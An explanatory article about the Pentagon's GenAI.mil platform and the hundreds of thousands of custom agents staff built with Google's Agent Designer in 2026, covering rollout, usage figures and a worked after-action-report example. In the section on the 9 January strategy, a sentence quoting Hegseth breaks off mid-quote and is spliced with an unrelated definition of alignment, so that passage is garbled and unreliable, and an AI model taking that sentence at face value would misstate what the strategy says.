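# The Half-Million Custom AI Agents Built on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil Platform

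## GenAI.mil before the agents, December 2025 to February 2026

GenAI.mil is the US Defense Department's internal web platform for commercial generative AI. In March 2026 the department gave the platform's users Agent Designer, a Google tool that lets people who cannot program build their own AI agents. By late June staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of them, according to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026), which runs the platform. In November a Google-sponsored page put the total above half a million.

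GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025, three months before the agent-building tool. During that first winter it worked mostly as a chatbot. More than a million people tried it, as the defense secretary had instructed, and many of them said they got very little guidance on how to use it.

### Models, chatbots and agents

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. When someone types a request, called a prompt, the model generates a reply piece by piece. It can draft a memo or summarize a manual, but it can also state something false in the same tone as something true, an error known as a hallucination. A chatbot is a program that lets people use such a model through conversation. The best known are Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. Many chatbots add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the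 software first searches a set of documents and passes what it finds to the model, so that the reply relies more on those documents and less on what the model learned in training.

Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) defines an agent as an autonomous system that uses a large language model to perform tasks without a person intervening at each turn. In practice, people use the word much more loosely. Some agents are just saved instructions, such as the format and tone a clerk might reuse for a weekly report. Others read from other systems and act on them, so a mistake can change a record or send a message before anyone has read it. A count of agents includes both kinds.

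### What the security labels cover

From the first day, all of GenAI.mil's tools were certified for controlled unclassified information (CUI) and Impact Level 5 (IL5). CUI is government information that is not secret but that law or policy requires agencies to protect. IL5 is the Defense Department's cloud security level for its most sensitive unclassified data. Nextgov reported in April that the agents staff build on the platform have an authorization to operate (ATO) at IL5. An ATO is the formal decision that a system is secure enough to run on a government network. Officials use these three terms whenever they describe the platform as safe.

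These labels concern data protection, so a system can hold all of them and still give wrong answers. They also do not open the platform to every kind of unclassified file. MeriTalk reported that when the Marine Corps adopted GenAI.mil, its rules barred personally identifiable information and protected health information as well as anything classified.

### The names of the department and the office

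The Defense Department's documents from this period use the name "Department of War". President Trump made this the department's secondary name in an executive order of 5 September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Formally changing the name would require an act of Congress.

In August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The office's name changed after Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the federal government (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order covers official correspondence, websites, reports and job titles, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after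 Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). It does not change existing AI regulations or mark a technical milestone; researchers generally use "superintelligence" only for hypothetical systems that exceed human abilities.

On 13 November the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, and its website moved from AI.mil to SI.mil. Existing programs were to continue without interruption, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Some agencies elsewhere in government were still writing "AI" in December, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). For anyone trying to follow GenAI.mil, the new website is a bigger problem than the new name. Vincent found that by late November its leadership page listed only the office's head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy, while earlier versions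 had shown more of the organization.

### From the military's own chatbots to Google's

The armed services had been using large language models for more than two years before GenAI.mil. In August 2023, under the Biden administration, the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima inside the CDAO to look for promising uses of generative AI and identify its risks. The task force issued early guidance, and in late 2024 the CDAO announced plans to close it. Meanwhile, the Air Force ran NIPRGPT, a chatbot that members of other services could also use, and the Army managed CamoGPT. A third system, AskSage, was also in use. Disputes over data ownership and purchasing complicated these efforts, according to DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025).

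Michael said few people used these tools because staff did not know where to go or what they could use AI for, and because "the rules were unclear" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*). Some had turned to public chatbots for their paperwork, which worried at least one official because anything a soldier pastes into a public chatbot leaves the government's control.

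The move to commercial models began on 14 July 2025, when the CDAO (2025) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four American AI companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The contracts covered access to the companies' language models, along with agent software and cloud infrastructure. Later that year the CDAO chose Gemini for Government, Google's package for government bodies, as the first product on a new department-wide site.

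Michael unveiled the site on 9 December at DefenseTalks, a conference hosted by the trade outlet DefenseScoop. He said 3 million employees, service members and contractors would have AI on their desktops by the end of the week, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025). The Department of War's official announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), said AI was already on every desktop in the Pentagon and at American installations around the world. It also promised "intelligent agentic workflows", three months before staff could build agents with Agent Designer.

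In its launch statement, Google Cloud (2025) described the product much more plainly, offering it for unclassified work such as summarizing policy handbooks, extracting key terms from statements of work and speeding up contracting. The company also promised never to train its public models on the department's data. Hegseth had introduced the site in a video as the future of American warfare, but 404 Media's *Pete Hegseth Says the Pentagon's New Chatbot Will Make America 'More Lethal'* countered that it appeared to be a custom chatbot interface for Gemini that could take some sensitive data. That description was about right for December 2025. Months later, Michael still described the platform's users as average employees, as distinct from warfighters in a combat command.

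### "I want YOU to use AI"

Most staff learned of GenAI.mil from a pop-up that appeared when they logged in on 9 December. It showed a stylized logo, a line about victory belonging to those who embrace innovation, a link, and the words "I want YOU to use AI". People in one senior Army official's office wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025), an article by the Pentagon's news service, reports that others suspected a cybersecurity test. Posters of Hegseth pointing like Uncle Sam went up in the Pentagon, and an email from him confirmed that the message was real.

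In his memo to the force, he told all personnel to log in, learn the platform and make it part of their daily work "immediately". He wrote that AI should be their "teammate" (also quoted in Adams, 2025). He mentioned tasks such as writing documents and conducting research, according to Lawfare, and promised that Gemini would be the first of several AI applications.

The launch announcement had promised free training for all employees. Nine days after the launch, the people who spoke to DefenseScoop had seen no formal training or comprehensive guide, only a ban on uploading personal data. Courses came later and had a waiting list. A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit said the tool had been "shoved into our face" and that he would not use it until someone told him which workflows it was for. Several people wanted to know who could see their prompts, how long the system kept them, and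 whether the companies would learn from them. Google's press release had already answered the last question, at least for its public models. People were still asking it, which suggests that little of the launch material had reached its intended readers.

Those who tried the platform mostly used it to write emails, memorandums, orders, awards packages and performance reviews. The last two are about particular people, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on personal data unless the user removes the names first and puts them back afterwards. An infantry corporal used the platform to write standard operating procedures for his company. He drafted the outline himself, told the model what each part had to achieve, and found that it covered points he had not thought of. A senior Army official considered Gemini one of the best models the military had given him, if not the best. A reservist used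 the platform to draft 60-day training plans and thought them passable, though they lacked the military's doctrinal terms and contained some "AI slop". Both the corporal and the reservist warned that its answers were not always correct.

The harshest criticism came from a defense official who knew the older systems well. The official said people were "furious" that GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT, which the Air Force was shutting down to make way for it. The department had written in its launch announcement that Gemini for Government checks its answers against Google Search, which "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". The official saw this feature as a danger. The earlier military chatbots searched document sets that their users had chosen and shared. The official said that Google's product drew by default on stored copies of web pages, and that users who needed answers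 from verified sources would have to find a setting nobody had told them about. The official called this "catastrophic for accuracy". Google pointed DefenseScoop to a document on how it curates its index and did not answer the specific questions.

Both sides may be right about different tasks. A web search will often correct a model's guess about general knowledge, but it is a poor source for a maintenance procedure or a regulation, where only the current official text is acceptable. DefenseScoop's sources were few and mostly anonymous, so their complaints don't show what 3 million people think. Officials attached to the older systems also had reason to resent the replacement. But both enthusiasts and skeptics complained about missing guidance, and the undersecretary's office that owns GenAI.mil did not answer detailed questions before publication.

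Service members asked whether anyone should use the tool for the risk assessment worksheets that units fill in before routine activities such as rifle range training. They also asked who would be blamed if the model made an error, nobody caught it and someone was hurt. Google's launch statement had listed "detailed risk assessments for operational planning" among the product's uses.

### The strategy of 9 January 2026

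A month after the launch, Hegseth signed a six-page AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026) released the following week. It aimed for an "AI-first" fighting force, mainly through seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with a single accountable leader and monthly progress reports to the deputy secretary and to Michael. Three concern warfighting: Swarm Forge, for trying out new ways of fighting with and against AI; Agent Network, for AI agents in battle management; and Ender's Foundry, for simulation. Open Arsenal and Project Grant are in the intelligence category. The remaining two, under the heading "Enterprise", are GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents.

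The strategy has two projects for agents. Agent Network covers work from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps that lead to a strike. Enterprise Agents covers office work and is meant to produce a "playbook" for developing and deploying agents quickly and securely. The agents that staff later built on GenAI.mil belong with the office work. Neither project's description mentions employees building their own agents, although the entry for GenAI.mil describes "democratizing" experimentation by giving all 3 million personnel access to leading models. That access is to be "at all classification levels", which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* noted was a new ambition for the platform, which then handled only unclassified data.

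Hegseth wrote that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...", alignment being the degree to which an AI system does what its users and makers intend. He listed obstacles in data sharing, authorizations to operate, testing and certification, contracting, and hiring as "blockers" to eliminate. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" could waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials cite GenAI.mil's authorization to operate as evidence of its security, but Hegseth had told his staff to speed up the process for granting such authorizations. That does not make a given authorization unsound. For example, one part of the department can save time by accepting another's approval instead of repeating the work, as the strategy calls for.

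Hegseth also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. GenAI.mil received the full version of Gemini 3.1 Pro in April, about eight weeks after Google's commercial customers did, though its users had already been using a preview for several weeks.

Hegseth told the CDAO to set up metrics for how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect the mission, and he wrote that future funding decisions would rest principally on those metrics. This is the passage most relevant to the later agent counts, because it gave the office a strong reason to publish the numbers it could get quickly. Logins and agents are easy to count, while effects on the mission are much harder to establish.

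### Five services and a million users

The military services adopted GenAI.mil within weeks. In January the Marine Corps authorized it for all Marines, civilians and contractors and said it would move overlapping general-purpose use onto the platform, while still allowing other tools such as CamoGPT. DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps makes GenAI.mil its official enterprise AI platform* reports that the Corps's message also makes every user responsible for checking the platform's output before using it for official purposes. The Department of the Air Force adopted GenAI.mil for both the Air Force and the Space Force, according to MeriTalk. The Army also adopted it but kept its existing models available. A Navy spokesperson called it the "mandated platform" for all Department of the Navy users.

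That made five of the six armed services by 2 February, as DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* (2026) reported. The exception was the Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and was developing its own tool, Ask Hamilton. On 9 February, the Pentagon announced that it would add ChatGPT to the platform, according to Harper's *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform* (2026).

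The user numbers for these weeks come from Google and the Pentagon, and they agree well enough:

| Date | Users so far | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Within a week of launch | 500,000 | Karen Dahut, head of Google Public Sector |
| Within a month of launch | 1 million | Karen Dahut |
| 2 February 2026 | 1.1 million | A Pentagon official |
| 9 February 2026 | More than 1 million | Pentagon press release |

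The press release, the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, presents the million users as two months' growth. If Dahut's dates are right, nearly all of them joined in the first month. The platform gained half a million users in its first week and another half million over the next three or so, a stretch that included Christmas. It then gained only about 100,000 between early January and early February, while the services were declaring it their platform of choice. One would expect this pattern when a pop-up and an order from leadership send everyone to look at something at once.

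The Pentagon's figure is for "unique users", so each person counts once, however often they return. Someone who opened the site on 9 December to see whether it was a hoax could count the same as someone who used it all day. Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, told Nextgov in April that the growth had been "organic" and that the department does not prescribe how people use the tools. His point about how people use the tools is fair, but his description of the growth as organic is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's memo or the Navy's mandate.

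The figure of 80,000 often given as the starting point for this growth comes from Pentagon officials, who were describing AI use across the department. James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said in September that roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began in January 2025, and that they had "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and other places (quoted in Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Michael had earlier used the same number for "AI users in December". The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* treats it as the number of people on GenAI.mil at launch, which cannot be right if the platform drew half a million people in its first week.

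The two officials' dates for the 80,000 figure are eleven months apart, and both can be right only if use of the older tools stayed flat throughout 2025. Mazol's version is more specific because he named the tools. Whichever date is right, the 80,000 were users of the military's earlier systems. The figure probably leaves out people who did their paperwork on public chatbots, whom the department could not easily count, so the number who had used generative AI for work before GenAI.mil was very likely higher.

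## How staff build an agent with Agent Designer, March 2026

GenAI.mil's users got Agent Designer on 10 March 2026. A user describes a job in ordinary English, and the software sets up an assistant for it, which the user can correct, keep and share. In the first months, the tool could access so little outside GenAI.mil that most of what people built was probably closer to a chatbot with saved instructions. Officials described the tool as a move beyond the chatbot, which was true of some agents.

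### The launch

In *Launch of Agent Designer*, a social media post from Emil Michael's office, the Department of War told all 3 million of its personnel that they could build assistants "with absolutely no coding experience needed". These agents could handle multi-step tasks and draw on various data sources, and teams could use them as soon as their makers shared them. The department suggested building agents to generate after-action reports, turn images marked as CUI into memos, or analyze financial data.

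Google's examples were more clerical. In *Gemini for Government*, Kelly (2026) wrote that agents could draft read-aheads (the papers people get before a meeting), list the action items from a team call, write award submissions, or break a large project into a checklist with dates. All of this was for unclassified work. Michael said in Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) that he had started with unclassified networks because most users were there, and that he planned to move on to classified and top-secret ones.

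Agent Designer came with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon had also promised staff ChatGPT and Grok, but it did not say at the launch whether the tool would work with either, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon says employees can create their own ‘custom AI assistants’*. Anthropic's models were no longer planned because the department had cut ties with the company after a dispute over autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic had sued the day before the launch.

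Users who did not want to build an agent could open one of the "several" that the Pentagon said were pre-built. Engadget's *Google to Provide Pentagon with Gemini-powered AI agents*, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, put the number at eight and mentioned three of their tasks: summarizing meeting notes, building budgets, and checking a proposed action against the national defense strategy. An agent for the last task needs little more than a paragraph of instructions and the strategy itself, which is a single document.

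By 23 April the CDAO had started releasing agents made with the new technology, adding to the original eight ready-made ones, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). The press sometimes listed image analysis and financial analysis among the agents already available, but the launch post presented them as things that staff could now make or do for themselves.

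Google and the CDAO were running regular training sessions and office hours, but these reached few people. Engadget reported that 1.2 million employees had used the chatbot since December and 26,000, or about one in 46, had completed AI training. Most people who opened Agent Designer that spring had very likely never taken a course on the platform.

### From a description to a working agent

Google publishes directions for the commercial version of Agent Designer, which belongs to a product named Gemini Enterprise. The version on GenAI.mil has the same basic design, though some buttons and features differ. In the commercial version, according to Google Cloud, the procedure runs as follows:

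1. The user clicks "Create agent" and types a description of what the agent is for and how it should behave. At this point the user can also attach files and choose which connected data sources the agent may use.
2. Gemini generates a first version of the agent.
3. The user tries it out in a preview, typing the kind of request that it will get in real use.
4. If the answers are wrong, the user types corrections into a chat pane, or opens the agent's settings and edits the instructions directly.
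5. The user can add starter prompts, which are sample requests for people who have not used the agent before, and can set times for it to run.
6. A click on "Create" puts the agent into service.

Users can also fill in the settings by hand instead of starting from a generated draft. The settings include a name, a short description, instructions, the Gemini model, data sources and tools, and a "Knowledge" section for reference files. Google recommends its faster Flash models for simple lookups and its Pro models for long reasoning or combining several documents.

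The first description can be very short. Google's tutorial *Create no code agents with Gemini Enterprise* has learners produce a supply-chain agent for a marathon from a single request that tells Gemini to include any subtasks and research needed. But Google Cloud warns against vague requests such as "Create a sales email agent." A better one adds a professional tone, a three-paragraph limit and a ban on personal information about the client. Google also suggests telling Gemini to ask questions before it builds anything, which helps people who know their job well but have never written it down as a procedure.

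Building an agent does not change the underlying model, so it is not training in the technical sense, although Kelly wrote that users could "train and build agents". An agent consists of that model plus the text and settings its maker has saved, and the software supplies the saved text again whenever someone uses the agent. Reference files work the same way. According to Google Cloud's newer instructions for the commercial product, the software loads uploaded files into the model's context window, which is the text a model can take into account at once, on every turn. The files may total up to 800,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, or very roughly 600,000 English words.

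That is plenty for a template or a unit's standing orders. For policy manuals and documents longer than 100 pages, Google recommends a connected data store, which the software searches for relevant passages. This matters to the military because much of its work depends on long regulations.

### What worked on GenAI.mil

A few weeks after the launch, DefenseScoop published *Improved but incomplete*, an opinion piece by Silas Schaeffer about using the GenAI.mil version. Schaeffer is an instructional design specialist who works on contract for the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the Joint Personnel Recovery Agency. He liked the agent builder and thought it was a step in the right direction, but he listed several things it could not do. His account reflects one person's experience that spring and may not hold for later months, because the product changed every few weeks.

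| Feature | Commercial product | GenAI.mil, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Building from a plain-language description | Yes | Yes |
| Saved instructions, reference files and prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Sub-agents | Yes | Yes |
| Scheduled runs | Yes | Yes |
| Reading from internal systems | Yes, through connectors | Not from SharePoint or email, according to Schaeffer |
| Emailing the result | Possible with connected mail tools | No, according to Schaeffer |
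| Sharing | By email address or link | One person at a time, with no link |
| Starting when something happens in another program | Yes | Not confirmed |
| Pausing until a person approves an action | Yes | Not confirmed |

**Sub-agents.** Google Cloud's *Agent Designer* distinguishes a single-step agent, which does one well-defined task alone, from a multi-step agent, in which a main agent hands parts of the work to sub-agents. For example, a main agent for contracting questions might send a question about deadlines to one sub-agent and one about required forms to another, then combine their answers. GenAI.mil's version has a button for adding sub-agents. They can make long instructions easier to manage, because each sub-agent gets only the rules for its own part, but they do not give the agent access to anything new.

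**Connectors.** A connector lets an agent read from another program or act in it. Google's examples for the commercial product are Gmail, Google Drive and the project-tracking program Jira. Schaeffer found that an agent on GenAI.mil could draw only on public sources and files that a user had uploaded. It could not access his email or SharePoint, the Microsoft system where many offices keep their documents. By his account, users could not follow Google's advice to put long manuals in a connected store.

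*Gemini for Government*, a June article by a Google manager (Moon, 2026), is more hopeful. It mentions GenAI.mil and then describes agents that "connect securely to existing systems and enterprise applications". Moon calls this a goal and is writing for public bodies in general, so her article doesn't establish that GenAI.mil had such links by then. The people who run the platform may have chosen the limits Schaeffer met. In the commercial product, an agent can use only the connectors and tools that an administrator has provided, according to Google Cloud's *Workflow Builder overview*.

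**Scheduled runs.** Schaeffer made an agent that produced a brief on personnel recovery news every morning, so schedules did work on GenAI.mil. The finer details come only from Google Cloud's *Schedule chat agent executions*, which covers the commercial product. In that product, the user stores a prompt and picks a frequency, from hourly to yearly, and the software sends the agent the prompt at each scheduled time. The runs use the owner's login credentials, which expire every 14 days, and the schedule stops working unless the owner renews them by hand. If GenAI.mil has the same rule, the scheduled runs of an agent whose owner has moved to another post will stop within two weeks, though the agent will still exist.

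**Sharing.** The Pentagon had promised that staff could share agents with their teams for immediate use. Schaeffer had to add colleagues individually, and they had to find the agent in a menu because there was no link to send them. The commercial product does have links. It limits sharing to 1,500 individual accounts per agent, according to Google Cloud's *Share a chat agent*, which is enough for a battalion but not a brigade. Administrators can require their approval for each request to share.

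In the commercial product, anyone who receives a shared agent can ask it about the files in its Knowledge section, even without permission to open them. An officer who attaches a roster to an agent and then shares the agent has in effect shared the roster. Each person's own permissions still apply to data that comes through a connector.

### An agent for after-action reports

An after-action report records what a unit planned to do, what happened, why, and what it should change. Agents that draft these reports were among the most popular on the platform by mid-April, according to an official cited in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). The example below is invented but uses only features that GenAI.mil had that spring.

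A sergeant's company has spent a day on the rifle range, and she has to write the report from other people's notes. She opens Agent Designer and types:

> Create an agent that drafts an after-action report from rough notes on a training event. Follow the attached template. Ask me about anything important that the notes leave out.

The template she attaches has four headings: plan, events, causes and recommendations. Gemini generates a name, a description and a set of instructions. She tries the agent in the preview with notes from an earlier exercise. The draft is too long, and it gives a reason for a delay that nobody had explained at the time. So she rewrites the instructions:

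> You draft after-action reports for a rifle company. Use only the user's notes and the attached template.
>
> 1. List the events in time order.
> 2. Compare them with the plan and state each difference in one sentence.
> 3. Give a cause only if the notes give it. Otherwise write "Cause not recorded."
> 4. Suggest one action for each problem. Assign it to a duty position, never to a named person.
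> 5. Write CHECK beside anything unclear.
>
> Keep the draft under two pages.

She saves the agent, opens it and pastes in the notes from the range:

> Plan: first firers on the line 0800. Actual 0925.
>
> Ammo truck went to wrong gate. Driver had last year's map.
>
> 42 fired, 38 qualified. Rest to reshoot, no date yet.
>
> Medic left 1430?? Did firing stop? Ask range safety officer.

The software joins the instructions, the template and the notes into one long text and gives it to the model. The numbered steps are simply part of that text. They make it likely that the model will cover each point in order, but no separate program checks that it has done so. If all goes well, the draft contains something like this:

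| Step | What the model writes | What the sergeant has to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Events | Firing began at 0925. The medic left at 1430 (CHECK). | The times, against the range log |
| 2. Differences | Firing began 85 minutes late. Four of 42 firers did not qualify. | The arithmetic |
| 3. Causes | The start was late because the ammunition truck went to the wrong gate. | Whether this is true, since the notes never say so |
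| 4. Actions | The operations sergeant should issue current maps. The training sergeant should set a date for the reshoot. | Whether those jobs belong to those positions |
| 5. Unclear points | CHECK whether firing continued without a medic. | The facts, with the range safety officer |

The entry under causes is the one a tired reader is most likely to accept without checking. The notes mention a late start and then a lost truck, and the model has inferred, as almost anyone would, that the lost truck caused the late start. It was instructed to give only causes that the notes give. The inference may well be right, but if the company started late because the range opened late, it will correct its maps and start late again next time.

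A mistake about the medic would be more serious. A model that dropped the question marks could write that firing stopped at 1430 when the medic left. The report would then describe a safety precaution that perhaps nobody took, and the sentence would read as smoothly as the rest.

The instruction to use duty positions keeps names out of the draft, but it doesn't keep names in the notes off the platform. Where the ban on personal data applies, she has to find and remove those names before she enters the notes.

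The Pentagon's launch post describes operators "automatically" generating such reports. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense used the word "draft", which the article stressed because a person is supposed to review the text before submitting it. Schaeffer's experience suggests that someone would at least have had to handle the text, because the agent could not email its work to anyone. The platform's document tool failed regularly, especially on tables and fonts, and could not make spreadsheet files. Users therefore often copied the text out by hand, though they could do so without reading it.

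### How little separates an agent from a saved prompt

Without Agent Designer, the sergeant could have got much the same draft by pasting her instructions from a text file into an ordinary chat, attaching the template and adding the notes. Saved instructions were useful because GenAI.mil had no memory from one chat to the next, as Schaeffer also complained, and without them she would have had to repeat the setup for each report.

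Agents are more useful when several people share them. If every platoon in the company drafts its reports with the same agent, the reports will have the same headings and follow the same rule about causes, and the sergeant can correct a bad instruction once for everybody. This is useful, but a good template would provide the same benefit. Schaeffer called Agent Designer a "customizable chatbot builder", and it works much like the custom GPTs in ChatGPT.

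Even with sub-agents, the agent would still start only when the sergeant pasted in her notes and finish when the draft appeared on her screen. She could have one sub-agent put the events in order, a second compare them with the plan, and a third look for statements that the notes do not support. The third might well catch the claim about the truck. Google recommends splitting up complex work this way and testing each part as it is added.

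She could schedule her agent to run every Friday at 4 p.m. without her starting it. But on GenAI.mil as Schaeffer described it, the agent could read only public sources and the files already uploaded to it, so it would write about the same day on the range every week. His own scheduled agent was useful because its source was the news, which is public and changes daily. Much of the military's office work concerns internal documents, and a schedule is of little use for that work unless the agent can fetch new ones.

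With connectors, the same agent could find new notes in a shared folder on Friday afternoon, write the report and email it to the company commander. Its instructions might be identical, but the commander would now receive the mistaken cause before the sergeant had seen it. In the commercial product, some scheduled runs pause until the user reviews the proposed action and clicks "Approve". According to Google Cloud, an agent in that product can also start in response to an event in another business application.

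Kliger, the chief data officer, told Nextgov in April that the platform was changing from a chat interface into one "where it can run tasks on its own". An agent could produce a morning news brief on its own, but one that handled a unit's paperwork from start to finish would have needed access that Schaeffer did not have.

### Whether this is "vibe-coding"

Two trade outlets described building these agents as "vibe-coding", slang for having an AI write a program from a description and using it without paying much attention to the code. Nextgov wrote that the Pentagon had entered its "vibe-coding era". Breaking Defense reported that Agent Designer and similar tools guide users through describing what they want, then code the agent for them.

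The term fits how people use the tool better than what they make. A user can describe a task in one line, accept whatever Gemini generates and never open the preview. But the sergeant in the example ended up with half a page of English instructions and a template, so she didn't have to trust code she couldn't read. Her commander could read the instructions in a minute and object to one of them.

An ordinary program usually does the same thing each time it gets the same input, but a language model may follow the rule about causes only some of the time, even with the same instructions and very similar notes. One good result in the preview is therefore weak evidence that an agent works. A careful builder would test it on several old sets of notes, including some with gaps and contradictions.

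Some GenAI.mil users do produce code with their agents. They have an agent built around the rules of Power Apps, Microsoft's kit for making simple office applications, write formulas, which they paste into an application for tracking training or leave requests. If they don't check the formulas, this is vibe-coding in the usual sense. The program is the application, which keeps running even if no one opens the agent again. The launch post's suggestion that comptrollers could "build apps" may refer to something similar.

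Google has since renamed the commercial tool Workflow Builder and divided what people build with it into chat agents and workflows, according to Google Cloud. Chat agents hold conversations, and their answers depend on what the user types. Workflows follow a set sequence of steps, which can include conditions and human approvals. The sergeant's agent is a chat agent. A workflow could start when range notes arrive in a folder, send any report of an injury to the safety officer, and wait for a signature before filing the rest. It would be a program in most respects, even if its maker had only described it in English.

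## The first 103,000 agents and how much they were used, March to April 2026

By mid-April 2026, about five weeks after the launch of Agent Designer, Defense Department staff had built more than 103,000 agents. The platform had recorded 1.1 million uses of them, an average of about 11 per agent. Most agents probably had fewer, because a few popular ones accounted for a large share of the total.

### The first week

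*How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, Defense One's Google-sponsored November page, gives the highest figure for the first week, over 40,000 agents. It also says that Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, had expected users to build only a handful. The page appeared almost eight months after the launch, and it doesn't quote Stanley or say when he made the prediction.

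Stanley gave a smaller number on 18 March, eight days after the launch. He told a conference of government contractors that staff had made about 8,000 agents within 48 hours and 20,000 so far, according to GovConWire's *War Dept Shifting From AI Strategic Enablement to Delivery Focus, Says CDAO* (2026). He also praised what staff were doing with the tool, saying that people with very little coding experience were identifying workflows in ways that "just are blowing our minds".

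He may have mentioned the handful of agents at a later event. Google Cloud's *Google Defense Roadshow* lists him as a speaker on a 5 August panel about GenAI.mil, moderated by a Google employee. At an Amazon conference around the end of June, he said the number of users had grown from 60,000 to over half the department, according to GovCIO's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. Other officials put the starting point at 80,000, so the figures in his speeches are probably approximate. If he did predict a handful of agents, he can hardly have meant it literally, because the department had invited 3 million people to build them, but he may well have expected far fewer than he got.

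The figure of 40,000 is hard to reconcile with Stanley's numbers. To get from 8,000 agents after two days to 40,000 after seven, staff would have had to build 6,400 a day, including over a weekend, compared with 4,000 a day at the start. Stanley's figure of 20,000 could have been a few days old when he gave it. Google could also have counted drafts that Gemini generated but nobody saved. Unless one of these explanations holds, the true number for the first week was probably closer to 20,000.

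### Counts from April and May

An official told Breaking Defense anonymously that staff had built 103,000 agents in less than five weeks. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary in the research and engineering directorate, gave a much shorter time at a conference on 23 April, saying, "Here we are two weeks later, we have 100,000 agents," according to DefenseScoop.

The anonymous official's "less than five weeks" is almost certainly right. Glassman cannot have meant two weeks since the launch, which was more than six weeks earlier. He may have been counting from the CDAO's release of its own agents, which he had just mentioned. He could also have meant that staff reached 100,000 agents within two weeks of getting the tool, but then they would have built 80,000 in the six days after Stanley's speech and almost none in the next three weeks.

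A month later, on 14 May, Stanley (2026) gave a House subcommittee a lower figure. *Written Statement for the Record* says that GenAI.mil had deployed "over 60,000 AI agents" through its "Agent Factory", apparently another name for the same tool.

| Date | Agents | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | About 8,000 | Stanley |
| 17 March | Over 40,000 | Google-sponsored page |
| 18 March | 20,000 | Stanley |
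| Mid-April | Over 103,000 | Anonymous official |
| 23 April | 100,000 | Glassman |
| 14 May | Over 60,000 | Stanley |

Stanley's office probably used old figures in the May statement. He said the platform had over 1.2 million users, the same number as in March. At the same hearing, his superior put the number at over 1.4 million in *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (Michael, 2026). A count of 60,000 agents would fit late March or early April.

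Alternatively, "deployed" may have a narrower meaning than "built", the word the officials used in April. Stanley's office might have left out agents that their makers started but never put to use, which would mean about four in ten of the 103,000 were abandoned drafts. Outdated numbers are the simpler explanation, but no official has said publicly what someone has to do before the platform counts an agent.

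TechRadar wrote that the pace "now exceeds" 20,000 new agents a week. That figure is the April total of 103,000 divided by five weeks, so it is an average for the whole period and doesn't show how many agents staff were building each week by April.

### Eleven sessions per agent

The Pentagon measures agent use in sessions, where a session is one use of one agent by one user. Spending an hour correcting a draft with an agent presumably counts as one session, as does opening the agent, reading one answer and leaving.

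The official gave Breaking Defense two session figures: more than 1.1 million in total, and a current average of about 180,000 a week. With the number of agents, they give:

- 1,100,000 sessions ÷ 103,000 agents = 10.7 sessions per agent since the launch
- 180,000 weekly sessions ÷ 103,000 agents = 1.7 sessions per agent per week
- 1,100,000 sessions ÷ 5 weeks = 220,000 sessions per week

The weekly average since the launch is about 40,000 sessions higher than the rate the official described as current. If 180,000 was the average for the latest two weeks, those weeks had 360,000 sessions and the three weeks before them had 740,000, or about 247,000 a week.

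Early trials could explain this. People who build an agent usually try it several times, and many of those who opened Agent Designer in March were only looking around. Leaders had encouraged them to do so; Glassman told DefenseScoop that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil. If each maker tried a new agent five times, the 103,000 agents would have produced 515,000 sessions, nearly half the total, before anyone had used one for work. This assumes that the platform counts a maker's tests as sessions, which is unclear from the official's definition. Leave around Easter, which fell on 5 April, may also have lowered the later figure.

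The official may instead have counted the two figures over different periods. At 180,000 a week, it takes 6.1 weeks to reach 1.1 million sessions. GovConWire reported that the tool opened at the beginning of March and had been available for two weeks when Stanley spoke on the 18th. If some staff had the tool from about 4 March, before the public announcement, six weeks would end in mid-April. The 180,000 would then be the average for the whole period, and use may not have fallen. But the official said "currently", which suggests a recent rate, so early trials seem the more likely explanation.

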